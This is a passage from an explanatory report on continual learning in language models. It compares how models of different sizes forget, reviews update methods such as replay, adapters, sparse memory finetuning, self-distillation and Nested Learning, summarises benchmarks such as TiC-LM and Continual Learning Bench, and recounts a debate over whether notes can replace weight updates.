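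But those questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The smallest model fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%. Both ended up near the level of guessing, and the largest fell further because it started higher. The models kept some of their ability on the reading-comprehension questions, which also have four options. There, the largest model forgot less, losing 66% of its lead over guessing while the smallest lost 81%.

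The most detailed evidence on size is from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, who trained models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on 12 kinds of text. Across 1,500 runs, a simple formula predicted how much worse the models became on general text. Without replay, and apart from a small constant, it is:

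rise in old loss = *A* × *D*^β / *N*^α

*D* is the amount of new data, *N* is the number of weights, and *A*, α and β depend on the kind of text. For scientific papers, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30. Making the model ten times as large therefore reduces the damage by 82%, and using ten times as much new data doubles it.

This formula allows a rough test of premise 2. Suppose every field needs a fixed number of weights, so a model that covers a hundred fields has a hundred times as many weights as a specialist in one. With α at 0.74, a lesson would do about a thirtieth as much damage to each field as it would in the specialist. Across all hundred fields, the total would be 3.3 times the specialist's damage, far less than a hundred times. Over the 12 kinds of text, α ranges from 0.32 to 0.81, which gives totals from 23 down to 2.4 times. Damage would still grow with breadth, but more slowly than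 the simplest version of the premise implies. This is an extrapolation, because the larger models in the experiments were not broader and none was close to the size of a leading model.

Bethune and colleagues also give a reason to worry more about large models. The smallest models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, and larger ones lost a smaller share. But progress takes much more computing time in a large model, so forgetting wasted more computing time in the larger models. A developer would need to spend that time again only to repeat the lost training, and in the same experiments mixing in 1% old data prevented most of the loss.

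Tests on larger language models show a weaker effect of size, or none:

- Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 combinations of model and training method. They counted questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, with a correction for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and slightly lower in larger models.
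- Shenfeld and colleagues taught chemistry questions to Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started out better, but all three gave up old abilities at about the same rate as they learned.
- Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, trained seven models with between 4 and 80 billion weights on legal and medical material and found no consistent link between size and forgetting.

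The result for Qwen conflicts with the formula, which would predict about two-thirds less damage at 14 billion weights than at 3 billion if α were 0.74. This may be partly because the formula describes how well a model predicts general text, while these three studies used benchmark tests. None of the results supports the idea that larger models forget much more, which Luo and colleagues' uncorrected figures seemed to show.

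### Size, knowledge and new data

All of these comparisons are about model size, but premise 2 is about breadth. A larger model usually knows more, but size and knowledge can have opposite effects on forgetting, because extra knowledge uses up the capacity that extra weights add.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, separated the effects of pretraining length and model size better than anyone else. They pretrained small language models and then trained them on more Spanish. Among models of the same size, those with longer pretraining forgot more. Among models that had reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without losing English, while one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

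By this measure a specialist can be worse off than a general model. If the general model in the earlier worked example stores a trillion weights, its 20 trillion training tokens come to 20 per weight. A specialist with 8 billion weights, trained on the same number of tokens, would have 2,500 per weight. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so the specialist could hold 2 to 4 gigabytes of information and the general model 250 to 500. The specialist benefits only if its knowledge is narrower by a similar factor. But these estimates may not apply to sparse expert models, and Marek and colleagues worked mostly with small models.

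More pretraining sometimes reduces forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues found this in image models, both with longer pretraining and with more pictures. Better features probably help while a model has spare capacity, with crowding outweighing that benefit as the model fills up. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports such crowding in a model with just 6 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites another case in which longer training removed the benefit of scale.

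How much a model forgets can depend more on the new data than on the model's size or what it had already learned. Han and colleagues trained the same models on mathematics, computer code or Korean, and measured how much worse they became at predicting other text. In a model with 410 million weights, mathematics lowered the typical probability of the correct next token by 4%, code by 8% and Korean by 48%. In a model more than three times as large, the figures were 5%, 8% and 40%. Korean did the most damage because it lacks many of the tokens that the old text uses. Unrelated subjects can therefore interfere with each other, because all text passes through the same output layer.

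| What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Loss after pretraining | Larger models forgot less (Marek and colleagues) |
| Length of pretraining | Size of a small language model | Longer pretraining led to more forgetting (Marek and colleagues) |
| Number of pretraining pictures | Size of an image model | More pictures led to less forgetting (Ramasesh and colleagues) |
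| New data | The model before the update | Korean caused 9 to 24 times as large a rise in loss as mathematics (Han and colleagues) |

None of these experiments varied breadth alone. A direct test would train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one covering ten fields and the other a hundred, and give both the same update. Premise 2 now lacks support, but would gain it if the broader model forgot more in total and the gap kept growing as more fields were added.

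A broader model takes more work to check after training, even if no field suffers more damage, because it has more abilities to test. Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-weight Qwen model on legal material. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following rose by 0.4% and 0.7%, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who looked only at the standard tests would have missed the drop. A specialist model that reads only English contracts doesn't need to be tested in other languages.

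Thede and colleagues' test suite uses 28 benchmarks and about 19,300 test items. In the worked example, a test ten times as long as the billion-token one would cost about $2,800, a third of the cost of updating the general model. That is still very little per user of a popular product.

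## Methods for updating one large model cheaply

Since testing is affordable, premise 3 depends mostly on forgetting. The premise fails if a developer can add new material to a large model without retraining it from scratch or losing much of what it can already do. The oldest way to do this is to continue the original training with some of the old data mixed in.

### Replay with a raised and then lowered learning rate

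The learning rate controls how much training changes the model with each batch of data. Developers usually raise it to a peak early in pretraining and lower it to about a tenth of that peak by the end. A model that continues training at the low rate adapts slowly to new data. Raising the rate again helps the model learn faster but also makes it forget what it learned earlier more quickly.

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, combined three steps:

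1. Raise the learning rate back to its old peak during the first 1% of the update.
2. Lower it gradually to a tenth of the peak.
3. Fill a fixed share of every batch with old training data.

They trained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of mainly English text, then updated it on 200 billion tokens of mainly German text. For comparison, they trained another model from scratch on both collections. Every update used 200 billion tokens in total, so each token replayed from the first collection replaced a new one.

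| Old data in each batch | Loss on the old text | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retraining from scratch on both | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Before the update, the loss on the old text was 2.17, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct next token. Without replay, that probability fell to 3%. With 25% replay, it fell only to just under 10%, and the average loss across the old and new text matched that of the retrained model. The update took 40% as much compute as retraining.

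A model with 10 billion weights needed only 5% replay to move from one English collection to a newer one. Updating it used half the compute of retraining and gave an average loss of 1.89, compared with 1.87 for retraining. The saving grows with every further update, because retraining repeats all the earlier data. A developer that started with one collection and added ten more of the same size would process 65 collections' worth of text if it retrained each time, but only ten if it updated the model instead.

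DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a similar recipe on a much larger scale. Ibrahim and colleagues report that it trained its sparse expert model DeepSeek-V2 on another 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay, starting from a copy saved before the learning rate had fallen. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) examines how much replay is worth the extra compute. The researchers trained models with between 99 million and 6 billion weights on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. They stored the old data on disk, where space is cheap, so the main drawback of replay was the extra computation. Each new token takes 1.33 times as much compute if old data fill a quarter of each batch, and twice as much if they fill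 half. Using compute for 25% replay reduced the loss more efficiently than using it for a larger model, but going from 25% to 50% was less efficient than enlarging the model.

They also added a step called Reptile. Every 500 batches, the program compares the current weights with those from 500 batches earlier and keeps only part of the change. In simplified form:

new weights = earlier weights + 0.1 × (current weights − earlier weights)

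This approximately favours weights where the gradients of different batches point in similar directions, so that learning from one batch also helps with the others. It adds almost no computation. The 6-billion-weight model updated with 25% replay and Reptile averaged 76.8 on three question-answering tests, compared with 72.6 for a model trained on all three languages together. The researchers had not expected the updated model to score higher.

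With 25% replay instead of 50%, a year of daily updates in the earlier worked example would cost about $4.1 million instead of $6.1 million.

But these updates were huge, at least 100 billion tokens each. Ibrahim and colleagues also got poor results when they fed a model one kind of text at a time, such as all the books and then all the computer code, so they recommend mixing the subjects. A developer can do that by collecting lessons from many fields before each update, which isn't possible if the model learns from every job as it finishes.

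Replay also requires the old data, which a firm that downloads an open model usually doesn't have. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object that a model has more to rehearse as it gains experience. A fixed share of replay keeps the cost from growing, but each old subject appears less often as new ones are added. The longest sequence in the 2025 experiments had five languages, too few to show whether a fixed share would still be enough after hundreds of updates.

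### Adapters

An adapter adds a correction made from two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, to a frozen base model. *B* starts as all zeros, so at first the adapter changes nothing. The rank sets the adapter's size. For the matrix with 4,096 rows and columns in the earlier example, an adapter has 8,192 weights at rank 1 and about 2.1 million at rank 256, an eighth as many as the matrix.

Adapters cut the arithmetic needed for training by about a third and let a developer train on far fewer machines. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), training all the weights usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as serving the model, while training an adapter takes only slightly more.

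Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested whether training adapters works as well as full training, using adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized collections of instructions and reasoning problems, models with high-rank adapters learned as much from each example as fully trained models. Those with lower-rank adapters did too, until the adapters reached their capacity. The adapters had to cover all the layers, especially the feedforward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. They also needed a learning rate about ten times that of full training.

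In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the training provides. With the usual methods, each attempt at a problem provides roughly one bit, because the only feedback is whether the attempt succeeded. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has 3 million weights, which is more than enough to store that.

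Learning from text requires more capacity. Memorising a token takes about one bit, and a weight can store about two bits. By this estimate, the rank-1 adapter could memorise 6 million tokens, and a rank-256 adapter with 700 million weights could memorise 1.4 billion. Neither could memorise the 10 billion tokens in the worked example's update. The estimate exaggerates the problem, since a model can learn useful things from a text without memorising every word. Still, adapters are better suited to teaching a model a skill than to updating its broad knowledge of the world.

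*LoRA Without Regret* measured learning but not forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared adapters with full training on programming and mathematics, using up to about 20 billion tokens, and found that adapters learned less and forgot less. Freezing the base model does not entirely prevent forgetting, because an active adapter affects every answer. Removing the adapter restores the original model but also removes what the adapter learned.

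A developer who wants to keep adding lessons can merge each adapter into the base model, but this changes the shared weights, so the damage can accumulate. Keeping the adapters separate avoids that, but the system then has to choose the right one for each request, and it begins to resemble a set of specialists that share a base.

Adapters are already in commercial use. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA, according to an article in Transformer. The article suggests that adapters work well for small changes to a model but are impractical for large ones, such as moving it to an unrelated subject.

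### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to add new facts to a model by changing only a small fraction of its weights. In a 22-layer model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced the feedforward part of one layer with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses the slot, and a value, a list of 1,024 numbers that the slot contributes to the calculation. For each token, the model searches the keys in four ways and combines the values of the 32 best matches from each search.

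Updating every slot that a new fact uses still caused forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore scored the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words that are distinctive of a document:

score = (slot's share of all slot uses in the new batch) × log((*B* + 1)/(*b* + 1))

*B* is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and *b* is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot used in all 1,000 scores zero, however often the new batch uses it. A slot that accounts for 1% of the uses in the new batch but is used in only nine background batches scores 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. The program updates only the 500 slots with the highest scores, which hold about half a million of the roughly one billion numbers in the memory.

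In the main experiment, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Lin and colleagues then tested it on a separate set of factual questions:

| Method | Drop in score on the separate questions |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 89% |
| Adapters | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

The three methods learned the new facts about equally well, but sparse memory finetuning forgot less. Part of this advantage came from the optimiser, since sparse memory finetuning used plain gradient descent and the other two used Adam. Sparse memory finetuning still forgot less when all three used Adam. With plain gradient descent, the other two forgot less than they did with Adam, but they also learned less.

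Sparse memory finetuning replaces replay with a stored count of how often ordinary text uses each memory slot. Learning still takes a fair amount of compute. Each batch held 64 paraphrases of one fact, each up to 64 tokens long, so the model processed up to about 4,000 tokens to learn a single sentence.

The experiments covered only facts, which a model could also look up in a document. Lin and colleagues hope to extend the method to skills such as programming, where looking things up helps less. A typical fact involved 100 to 500 slots, but a better way of finding bugs might depend on many more, including slots that the model uses for everything else.

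The method also requires a model with a memory layer, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already finished pretraining. These models learned new facts with minimal forgetting. Training all the weights instead taught them little and severely damaged their mathematical reasoning.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Developers often teach a model a skill by training it to copy demonstrations written by someone else. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning. They taught a 3-billion-weight language model mathematics, chemistry and software tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model to pick up a can. Both methods reached similar scores on the new tasks, but copying demonstrations caused substantial forgetting, while reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged. The researchers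 found that forgetting depends on how far training shifts a model's output probabilities.

A small example shows why. Suppose a model answers a question with A half the time, B 10% of the time and C 40% of the time, and that A and B are both correct. Reinforcement learning works from the model's own answers, so A and B keep their ratio of five to one and rise to 83% and 17%. If the demonstrations always use B, copying them raises B to 100%. The model is now always right in both cases, but it has changed by different amounts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change:

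KL = sum over all answers of: new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

The result is 0.51 for reinforcement learning and 2.30 for the demonstrations. *RL's Razor* found that a version weighted by the old probabilities predicted forgetting slightly better. In a test with a small image model, it explained 96% of the variation, compared with 93% for the version above.

In the same image test, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed correct demonstrations that were as close as possible to the model's existing answers. Training the model to copy them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage does not come from reinforcement learning itself.

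Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and in the earlier comparison of training costs it took about four times as many accelerator-hours as demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to learn from demonstrations without a score. Their method uses the same model as both student and teacher:

1. The student receives a question and writes its own answer.
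2. The teacher receives the question together with an expert's demonstration. For each token of the student's answer, it calculates which tokens it would have considered likely.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student learns to answer as if it had seen the demonstration. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems on its own and all of them with a demonstration. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to copy the demonstrations. In another experiment, a single model learned three skills in a row without losing the earlier ones. When it was trained to copy demonstrations instead, it got worse at each skill once it started on the next.

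This protection takes more computation. The student uses about 2*N* operations per token to write an answer, the teacher uses 2*N* to assess it, and learning takes 6*N*. The total of 10*N* is two-thirds more than ordinary training, about the same increase as 40% replay, but the developer does not need the old data. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between the two methods when a model learns only one task. The extra compute is therefore mainly worth using when a model has earlier abilities to protect.

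The method also depends on the model's ability to use a demonstration. If the model still cannot solve a problem with an example in its context window, the teacher provides no useful training signal. This probably favours large general models, which tend to be better at learning from examples, although *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) applies the idea to small ones.

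A model may stay close to its previous version after every update and still end up far from the original. *iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes two changes to limit this drift. The student moves only part of the way towards the teacher at each token, and a penalty discourages it from moving away from a frozen copy of the original model. On tests of old abilities, 73% of the scores stayed within half a point of the original, compared with 52% for the best alternative. Over years of learning, however, the penalty would also start to hinder changes the developer wants. Replacing the frozen copy with a newer one would solve that but let the drift continue.

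### Layers that update at different speeds

The methods above all train the model separately from serving it. Researchers at Google have designed models whose weights also change while processing input. Their Titans design, published in December 2024, combines a frozen core with a small memory network. When the input differs sharply from the memory network's prediction, a small training step stores the input in that network's weights.

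Nested Learning, which followed in November 2025, updates different parts of a model at different rates. In its model, Hope, a chain of blocks replaces each ordinary feedforward layer. Each block adds up its weight changes as it processes a stretch of text, then applies them all at the end. One block might update every thousand tokens and another every million. The faster blocks can then take in new material quickly while the slower ones preserve older knowledge.

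In one experiment, the researchers put such blocks into a Llama 3 model, trained it on another 15 billion tokens, and then taught it two rare languages, first Manchu and then Kalamang. A standard model that learned both in its context window lost much of its Manchu after learning Kalamang. The version with three speeds translated Manchu nearly as well as if it had learned no other language.

This approach could remove the need for a separate training run after each new experience. But if the fast blocks learn from each user separately, users no longer share all their weights, which makes their requests harder to batch.

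Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough. Liu thinks the idea already existed and the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less." People still have to supply neatly packaged data, and the algorithm has to determine which parts of the model to update and when. Running several learning systems at once also makes it difficult to find which one caused a mistake. Liu thinks human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it is trying to solve.

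Scale is another problem. The Hope models had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion by outside estimates. The roboticist Chris Paxton thought Hope was far from ready for anything beyond toy tasks. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that the work so far would be enough for continual learning.

### Where the changes happen

Premise 3 is too strong for updates that a developer runs centrally. A developer that still has the old data can refresh a large model for a fraction of the cost of retraining, and DeepSeek has done so with trillions of tokens. Cursor updates all the weights of its coding model about every five hours. It trains on the current model's own output, so *RL's Razor* would predict relatively little forgetting, but a model that only writes code is a poor test of whether the approach works for a very broad model. The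 premise is more plausible for a model that learns immediately from each job, where the evidence against it comes from small models, lists of facts and short sequences of skills.

Most of the cheaper methods limit where learning can change the model. Adapters confine changes to added weights, sparse memory finetuning confines them to a few hundred slots, and Hope makes its quickest changes in its fast blocks. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, calls this strategy isolation. It rates the training cost as low, but storage grows as the model gains modules, and separating new material from old can make it harder to use one to help learn the other. Replay needs a lot of stored data and more training, but it helps a model combine old and new knowledge in the same weights.

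Changing few weights does not guarantee that a model will forget little. In the image test from *RL's Razor*, various measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed few weights in their tests because the number format they used for training rounded many tiny changes to zero. With a more precise format, the changes were no longer sparse and the model performed just as well, which counts against some researchers' suggestion that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because it changes few weights.

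An update's effect on the model's output seems to matter more than the number of weights it changes. Changing a memory slot that the model uses only for one swimmer's career does not affect its answers about chemistry. An adapter that is active for every request can alter every answer, even if it contains few weights. Isolation therefore works best when the model uses the changed part only for related requests.

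A developer can get this benefit without splitting the model. One system can keep separate slots or adapters for different subjects on a shared base, so an improvement to the base can help every subject. Independent models would isolate changes more completely, but a lesson useful to several of them would have to be added to each one.

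## Benchmarks of continual learning, and notes as an alternative to updates

To benchmark continual learning, researchers train a single model on several tasks in order and test it on all of them after each stage. The scores measure how much the model forgets and whether learning earlier tasks helps with later ones. Some benchmarks also test agents that keep notes instead of updating their weights, an approach that could make many updates unnecessary.

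### How the scoring works

The usual measures come from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). They use a table in which *R*(*i*, *j*) is the accuracy on task *j* after stage *i*, and row 0 holds the scores before any update. In this invented example, a model learns about tax, then insurance, then chemistry:

| | Tax | Insurance | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 40% | 35% | 30% |
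| After stage 1 (tax) | 80% | 45% | 28% |
| After stage 2 (insurance) | 84% | 82% | 30% |
| After stage 3 (chemistry) | 66% | 78% | 75% |

Backward transfer compares the final score on a task with the score right after the model learned it. For *K* tasks, it is the average of *R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*) over every task except the last:

backward transfer = [(66 − 80) + (78 − 82)] / 2 = −9 points

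A negative result means that the model forgot. Forward transfer shows how much the earlier stages improved a task before the model had any lessons in it. It is the average of *R*(*k* − 1, *k*) − *R*(0, *k*) over every task except the first:

forward transfer = [(45 − 35) + (30 − 30)] / 2 = +5 points

Learning about tax helped with insurance, but nothing helped with chemistry.

The result depends on the starting point. Lessons on insurance raised the tax score from 80% to 84%, and it then fell to 66%. The loss is 14 points under backward transfer, which is measured from the 80%, but 18 under another common measure, which uses the best earlier score. AI Engineer's *Continual learning*, an online explainer, also warns that averages can hide such losses. In the invented table, the average over all three tasks rose from 65% to 73% in the same stage that the tax score fell by 18 points.

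### Ten years of web pages, one month at a time

Most experiments with replay involve a handful of large updates, while a deployed model might need hundreds of small ones. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested 113 updates in a row. They sorted pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, into 114 monthly collections from May 2013 to July 2024. They first trained models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the earliest month, then divided the remaining budget of up to 330 billion tokens equally among the later months.

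For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one about every two years, each on all the months of data available by then. Together, these models used 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as the longest run of updates. The table compares the loss (lower is better) of 3-billion-weight models with that of a model trained from scratch on data from the whole period.

| Method | Tokens | Older months | Current month | Later months |
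|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, with a peak learning rate that falls from month to month | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Without replay, the model predicted new pages best but forgot old ones. A loss 0.082 higher makes the correct next token about 8% less likely. With replay and a falling learning rate, one continually updated model did almost as well as the retrained series on older months. It did better than the series on current and later months, partly because the retrained models were up to two years out of date.

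These results partly ease the concern that a fixed share of replay will leave too little for each earlier period as a model accumulates experience. In the last update, each earlier month supplied only about 13 million tokens, less than half a per cent of the total, and the model still forgot very little. But successive web crawls overlap. Performance on facts from Wikipedia often peaked years after the matching crawl, even without replay, probably because later crawls contained the same facts. In a sequence of unrelated subjects, a model would see fewer of the earlier facts again.

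The best learning rate also differed from the one in Ibrahim and colleagues' recipe, which returns to the original peak for each update. Without replay, Li and colleagues got the best results with a peak one-thirtieth of that used in the initial training, probably because their updates were smaller and more frequent.

Replay helped with some subjects and hurt with others. Replaying old data in half of each update lowered the loss on older mathematics questions by 0.048, but raised it by 0.040 on documentation for PyTorch, a programming library. PyTorch dates from 2016, so replay trained the model on pages from before the library existed. This modestly favours specialists, since each could use the share of replay that suits its subject. But a general model could also vary the share by subject, and Li and colleagues suggest adaptive replay as a next step.

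Updating sometimes fell short of retraining. On 22 general tests, the best continually updated model averaged 50.1, compared with 50.6 for the model retrained at the end. No method beat retraining on every test.

### Eight methods on one small model

TiC-LM mostly measures how well models predict text, and all its methods change the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares such methods with ones that only change what the model reads. The researchers used Qwen3-8B for most of the work and tried eight methods:

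- **Prompts:** GEPA rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. ACE maintains a playbook of written advice.
- **Supplied answers:** SFT trains the model to copy them. SDFT, adapted from Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation, also holds the model close to its own state after the previous stage.
- **The model's own attempts:** GRPO rewards attempts that beat the group's average, and SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse attempts.
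- **Compressed context:** Cartridges trains a compact memory that the frozen model uses with every question. In-place TTT adjusts some weights while the model reads an input and resets them afterwards.

The researchers first taught the model to use software tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, and then about biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern, but less severely. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

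Some of GEPA's loss may come from answer formatting. Finance answers must appear in a box and biology answers inside a tag, and an answer in the wrong format scores zero. GEPA carries a single prompt from stage to stage, so instructions written for biology could put a correct finance answer in the wrong format. Liu and colleagues' EFRE, which keeps separate prompts for different kinds of work and tests every rewrite, lost an average of only 0.3 points on earlier tasks with the same model and a similar sequence of subjects. Some ways of managing notes therefore produce prompts that fit each stage quickly and then degrade, but better management can prevent much of that degradation.

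For changed facts, the researchers compared versions of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They trained the model on facts that had changed and tested it on both changed and unchanged facts. Many of the supposed changes were only reformatted or reordered entries. After the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, they found no trade-off between learning new facts and keeping old ones. Before these corrections, GEPA had learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged ones had fallen from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and SDFT's had fallen from 0.30 to 0.15. In the corrected results, SDFT no longer damaged old facts, but it didn't learn new ones either. GRPO and SDPO did best, reaching about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. The gain is small, but each weight-training method had only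 about 16 training steps per stage.

In the test of gradual drift, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. ACE improved on past years but failed on future ones, and GEPA and GRPO also got worse on future ones. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. However, the test included only 50 reports per year, and near the end of the sequence only one future year remained, so chance alone would typically shift a score there by about 7 points.

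The agent tasks were chains of linked jobs in web applications, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. An 8-billion-weight model failed all the three-step chains at first. After training on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of the three-step chains but only 6.7% of the ten-step chains. Notes and training both helped, but the researchers tried them on different models, so the results don't show which works better.

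### Memory around a frozen model

Larger models may make better use of notes than Qwen3-8B does. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with several kinds of memory. The benchmark has six series of related problems, 301 in all, from software repairs and sales forecasts to poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. It scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries, so it benefits from remembering what it has found. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

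A strong model can score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues run each agent twice, once with its memory and once with a reset before every problem. The difference is the gain, which they divide by the room for improvement:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 available points, or 25%.

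| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
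| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Keeping the whole history worked at least as well as most of the purpose-built memory systems, but its lead over the best of them is small. Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, where the figures differ slightly from the paper's, Mem0 has the higher gain, at 22.4% to 18.9%.

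The best agent captured only a quarter of the available improvement. A perfect score may be out of reach even for an agent that learns everything it can, and the benchmark does not yet have human scores for comparison. Still, the agents made some avoidable mistakes that more storage would not have prevented. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) described a sales forecaster that lowered its forecast after one round of feedback, judged the change too large, and returned to its original mistake instead of trying a number in between. Another agent had a notepad but dismissed a relevant medical study on the mistaken grounds that it used different definitions.

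Asawa cautions that the sequences may have been too short to reveal the limits of plain context. The longest has 120 problems. The twelve systems on the leaderboard use models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer models have since scored higher on other benchmarks. None of the systems updates its weights, so the results show how much notes can help but not whether training would help more.

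Newer benchmarks test learning from other kinds of experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents professional tasks and controls when they receive feedback and can revise their work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research projects and measures how earlier projects affect the starting point, search and final result of later ones.

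### Can notes replace updates?

The second half of the case against a large general model is that it has no low-compute alternative to changing its weights. An agent that could learn everything it needed from notes would avoid both retraining and the forgetting it causes, however broad its model was.

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that notes cannot replace updates to the model. In his example, saxophone students who learn from notes fail because practice produces many small adjustments that nobody can put into words. He finds that language models make better suggestions within a session after he rewrites their bad paragraphs, but they lose that understanding when the session ends. A summary of the session preserves only part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because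 the summary left out the reason for it. Patel adds in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that even notes from an endless line of students would never enable a beginner to play well on the first try.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied on his blog Interconnects that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thought models do badly at Patel's tasks because nobody gives them enough information. Using OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, he estimated that everything on his blog came to only about 500,000 tokens. That would fit into an existing model's context window, but he had never tried giving a model all of it. He expected longer contexts, better retrieval and more computing power to produce systems that seem to learn continually, even if they don't learn as people do. He predicted much better management of context in 2026 and something that feels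 like rapid adaptation in 2027.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubts the saxophone analogy because an AI system can consult millions of tokens of notes, write its own tools, and send the same student back in the same state of mind any number of times. He is confident that, with enough work, he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly. To avoid losing the programming improvement, he suggests putting the reason for it in a comment next to the code, where the agent will see it before making a change.

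How well notes can replace weight updates depends on what the agent has to learn. Notes suit facts, procedures and anything the agent can turn into a program. They work less well for a skill made up of many slight preferences, such as an editor's sense of which clip will interest an audience, though a large collection of examples may convey some of it. An agent also has to recognise that a note is relevant before using it, whereas a lesson in its weights can affect any answer. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tests this directly by checking whether systems use a new fact when a question only hints at it. The paper reports systematic shortcomings in this and in combining new facts with old knowledge.

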